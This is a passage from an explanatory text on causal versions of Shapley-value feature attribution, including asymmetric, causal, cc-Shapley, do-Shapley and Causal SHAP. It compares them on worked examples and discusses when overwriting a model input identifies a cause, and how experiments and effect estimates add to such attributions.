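The method needs only a partial order of the features. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, and required age, sex, native country and race to come before the other eight features. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, which accounted for about 3% of the network's accuracy. The network gets much of its information about sex from features such as marital status and occupation, and ordinary Shapley values assign the credit to those features.

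Conditional expectations are the weak point because they can't distinguish a cause from a correlate. Suppose X and M correlate only because they share a hidden cause. We would then have no reason to put either first, so both orders would count and X would get 0.16, even though setting X would change neither M nor the output.

### Causal Shapley values

Heskes and colleagues keep all the orders and change the value function instead:

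v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

Here f is the network's output. We set the features in S by hand and let the absent features change according to the causal graph. In the vaccination example, v is 0.5 for the empty coalition, 0.82 for {X}, 0.9 for {M} and 0.9 for both. X adds 0.32 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.16. M adds 0.4 when it comes first and 0.08 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.24.

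The method also splits each value into a direct effect, through the feature's own input, and an indirect effect, through the other features it affects. All of X's 0.16 is indirect and all of M's 0.24 is direct. Marginal SHAP values contain only direct effects, so X got zero.

These are also the conditional SHAP values, but the two methods give different results if we reverse the arrow between X and M. Setting X then has no effect on M, so the causal Shapley values become 0 for X and 0.4 for M, while the conditional values stay at 0.16 and 0.24.

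Heskes and colleagues show the difference between marginal and causal Shapley values on a model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. The model predicted about 6,100 rentals on a day in October and 6,200 on a day in December, both at about 13 °C. Marginal values explained both predictions in nearly the same way, by temperature. Causal values also gave credit to the season, which affects the temperature, and so reflected that 13 °C is mild for December. The model was XGBoost, not a neural network, and there were no known correct attributions to compare the values with.

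The method requires a partial causal order of the features. For each group of features whose order we don't know, we also have to specify whether they correlate because of a common cause or because they influence one another. Heskes and colleagues propose this compromise because they consider it unrealistic to require a full causal graph.

They also compared the symmetric and asymmetric versions on neural networks trained to compute XOR. At the input (0, 0), each feature has a value of −1/4 when the two are independent. If we declare that the first feature precedes the second, although it has no influence on it, the asymmetric values become 0 and −1/2. The symmetric causal Shapley values, which average over all feature orders, stay at −1/4. An asymmetric ranking can therefore depend on a declared order that makes no difference to the data.

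Averaging over all orders has a disadvantage too, because the value of X is only half the effect of setting X on the output. In the breakfast example, the network's average response to a larger breakfast is zero, but the causal Shapley value of C is −3.2 on the logit when C is 100, because half of the orders set glucose first, and in those a larger breakfast can't raise glucose. Martin and Haufe computed causal Shapley values for the probability of diabetes and also found negative values for large breakfasts.

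### cc-Shapley

Martin and Haufe designed cc-Shapley (causal context Shapley) to remove this kind of credit. It measures the true outcome Y instead of the network's output, and treats the feature it is scoring differently from the rest. When feature j joins a coalition S, its contribution is

E[ Y | xⱼ, do(S) ] − E[ Y | do(S) ]

so we observe feature j but set the features in S by hand. Setting glucose erases the arrows into it, and breakfast then tells us nothing about diabetes. For a glucose reading of 135 and a breakfast of 100, the results are:

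| Method | Glucose | Breakfast | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional Shapley values | 0.04 | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| cc-Shapley | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |

The patient's actual chance of diabetes is 0.15 below the average, so cc-Shapley values no longer add up to the difference they are supposed to explain. Martin and Haufe accept this loss of efficiency so that they can treat features unequally. They prove that a feature gets a value of zero if the graph has no open path between it and the outcome, where a path through a collider counts as closed.

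Their largest experiment used 3,000 random linear systems with eight features. For each system, they compared how strongly X1 on its own predicts Y with how strongly it does so after observing X2 and after setting X2. When X2 was mainly a collider, observing it usually changed the coefficient of X1 a lot, while setting it left the coefficient almost the same. They recovered the graphs from the data with an algorithm that relies on linear relations and noise that isn't normally distributed, both of which held in the simulation.

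In the BMI simulation, cc-Shapley restored the positive contribution of BMI. Martin and Haufe also tested it on real measurements of eight proteins with a published causal graph, predicting the level of one protein, PKA. Higher levels of another protein, PKC, are associated with slightly higher PKA. Conditional Shapley values for PKC were mixed or even negative, while its cc-Shapley values stayed slightly positive. These results fit the theory, but nobody knows the correct attribution for these proteins. The experiments used linear models and XGBoost, not MLPs, and the method requires fitting two models for each combination of feature and coalition.

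The "causal" in the name refers to the other features. The feature being scored gets credit for any association with the outcome, so ice cream sales still get 0.32. cc-Shapley measures how informative a feature is about the outcome, without the distortion from colliders, so it does not answer any of the three questions.

Martin and Haufe also discuss do-Shapley, a method from 2022 that sets every present feature by hand and measures the true outcome. It gives ice cream sales zero, and it gives zero to both glucose and breakfast because neither causes diabetes. It does address the question about changing the outcome, although its values are again averages over orders. The table compares the methods on the examples with X and M, at X = M = 1, with effects measured against leaving everything alone:

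| Method | Common cause: X | X causes M: X, M | M causes X: X, M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 0.32 | 0, 0.4 | 0, 0.4 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.32 | 0.16, 0.24 | 0.16, 0.24 |
| Asymmetric Shapley | 0.32 | 0.32, 0.08 | 0, 0.4 |
| Causal Shapley | 0.32 | 0.16, 0.24 | 0, 0.4 |
| cc-Shapley | 0.32 | 0.16, 0.24 | 0.16, 0.4 |
| do-Shapley | 0 | 0.16, 0.24 | 0, 0.4 |
| Effect on Y of setting the feature to 1 | 0 | 0.32, 0.4 | 0, 0.4 |

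Causal and asymmetric Shapley values explain how the network's output changes when features change in the world. If the network relies on a feature that is correlated with the outcome but doesn't cause it, as it does with ice cream, these values still give that feature credit.

### Learning the graph from data

Most people don't have a causal graph. In *Causal SHAP*, Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to learn one. They use the PC algorithm, which starts with a line between every pair of variables and removes it if the two variables are independent, either outright or after accounting for some of the others. It then turns the remaining lines into arrows wherever the pattern of independence determines a direction. A second algorithm, IDA, estimates the strength of each arrow.

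Causal SHAP computes Shapley values with a value function like that of Heskes and colleagues, then multiplies each value by its feature's share of the total estimated causal effect on the true outcome. It then rescales the results to add up to the difference in the model's output.

In a simulated dataset, smoking and stress raised both the risk of lung cancer and coffee drinking, and coffee had no effect on cancer. KernelSHAP gave coffee a value of 1.95, compared with 3.24 for smoking and 0.36 for stress. Causal SHAP gave coffee zero, because it assigns a weight of zero to any feature with no path of arrows to the outcome in its causal graph. The test shows that the PC algorithm found the right graph for three features with linear relations.

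On two medical datasets, Ng and colleagues added features to a random forest's input in the order each method ranked them and measured how well the forest predicted. The area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking of cases, was 0.8594 for Causal SHAP and 0.8589 for the best other method on one dataset, and 0.6271 and 0.6263 on the other. Both differences are much smaller than the variation between runs, which was about 0.02. A method can also score well on this test by ranking predictive features first, whether or not they cause the outcome.

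PC assumes that there are no hidden common causes. If the data included only ice cream sales and drownings, PC would connect them because they are related. Even without hidden variables, it often can't determine which way the arrows point. In the vaccination example, the data show only that X and Y are independent once we know M, which would also be true if M caused both. PC would leave the lines without arrowheads, and the estimated effect of X on Y could be either 0.64 or 0.

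The weighting also makes the result hard to interpret, because Causal SHAP combines the model's response to changed features with an estimate of their effect on the true outcome. The final number measures neither by itself. For example, if a model relies on coffee drinking, overwriting that input changes the model's output, but Causal SHAP assigns it a value of zero.

### When overwriting an input does identify a cause

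Under some conditions, the simple test from the last section is enough. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, study the average change in output when we switch one yes-or-no input from 0 to 1 and keep the others fixed. They prove that this average differs from zero exactly when the feature is a direct cause of the outcome, provided that

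- no feature is an effect of the outcome;
- there are no unobserved variables;
- the model has learned the probabilities in the data exactly;
- every independence in the data reflects a missing connection in the graph, which rules out cases such as XOR with fair coins.

The examples in this section show why the conditions matter. The breakfast example violates the first condition because glucose is an effect of diabetes. The ice cream example has an unobserved variable, the weather. The vaccination example meets all four conditions, and the test correctly identifies antibodies as the only direct cause. It doesn't identify vaccination because vaccination is an indirect cause, and the test detects only direct ones.

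Cheng and colleagues also cover some cases with unobserved variables, where a nonzero result can mean that the feature is a proxy for a hidden cause, as ice cream sales would be for hot weather. Such a result helps a domain expert judge whether the model is sensible, but it doesn't help anyone predict the effect of banning ice cream.

The requirement of exact learning is hard for a small network with collinear features to meet, because the test depends on correct outputs for feature combinations that are rare in the data.

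### The cause of a single decision

SHAP values can also mislead someone who wants to know what caused one past decision. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that checks men's credit scores and rejects everyone else without checking. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. SHAP attributes the rejection about equally to her gender and her credit, although the bank never looked at her credit.

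A bank that checked credit first, and asked about gender only if the score was good, would make the same decision as the first bank for every applicant. SHAP would give the same values, although Alice's credit would now be the reason for the decision. No method that uses only inputs and outputs can distinguish the two banks. Urbaniak and colleagues' alternative, probabilistic causal impact, holds some intermediate steps at their actual values while varying a possible cause. It requires a causal model that includes those steps and can simulate what would have happened otherwise.

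### What an experiment or an effect estimate adds

In an article in the shap library's documentation, Scott Lundberg and four co-authors warn against looking for causal insight in predictive models. They simulate a company that predicts which customers will renew a subscription. The SHAP values link more reported bugs to a higher predicted chance of renewal, and bigger discounts to a lower one. This happens because customers who need the product use it more and so run into more bugs, and because the company gives discounts to customers it expects to lose. The SHAP values are therefore not evidence that adding bugs or ending discounts would increase renewals.

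If we have measured the common cause, we can estimate the effect of X by comparing cases that share the same value of Z, then averaging over how common each value is:

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = Σ (over z) P(Y = 1 | X = 1, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

On hot days, the chance of a drowning is 0.9 regardless of ice cream sales, and on other days it is 0.1. The average is 0.5 for both high and low sales, so the estimated effect of sales is zero, which is correct.

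It is hard to know which variables to hold fixed when estimating a causal effect. If we compare vaccinated and unvaccinated people with the same antibodies, the vaccine appears useless. If we compare people with the same glucose reading, a large breakfast appears to prevent diabetes. So we should adjust for common causes, but not for colliders, such as the glucose reading, or for mediators, such as antibodies, when we want the total effect. When we overwrite one input of a network, we hold all the other inputs fixed, including any mediators and colliders.

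Prediction models can still help estimate a feature's causal effect. Lundberg and his co-authors recommend double machine learning when the common causes of the feature and the outcome are known and measured. One model predicts the outcome from those common causes, another predicts the feature from them, and we then check whether the two models' errors are related. An MLP can serve as either model, but someone has to choose the common causes.

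An experiment avoids that choice. If we set X by a coin flip, nothing else can influence it, including causes that nobody has thought of. With 400 cases in each group and an outcome that occurs half of the time, the standard error of the difference is about 3.5 percentage points, so the vaccine's effect of 64 points would be easy to distinguish from zero. But an experiment measures the effect only for the kind of people or cases it includes, and it may be too slow, too expensive or unethical.

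A SHAP ranking can suggest what to test, but the list of candidates should also include known or suspected causes of the top features, because a cause can have a SHAP value of zero, as vaccination did. These experiments are much easier to run for a probe, because its features are activations in a larger model. A researcher can change an activation, run the later layers and record what the model does, as Xie and Al-Moubayed did with GPT-2.
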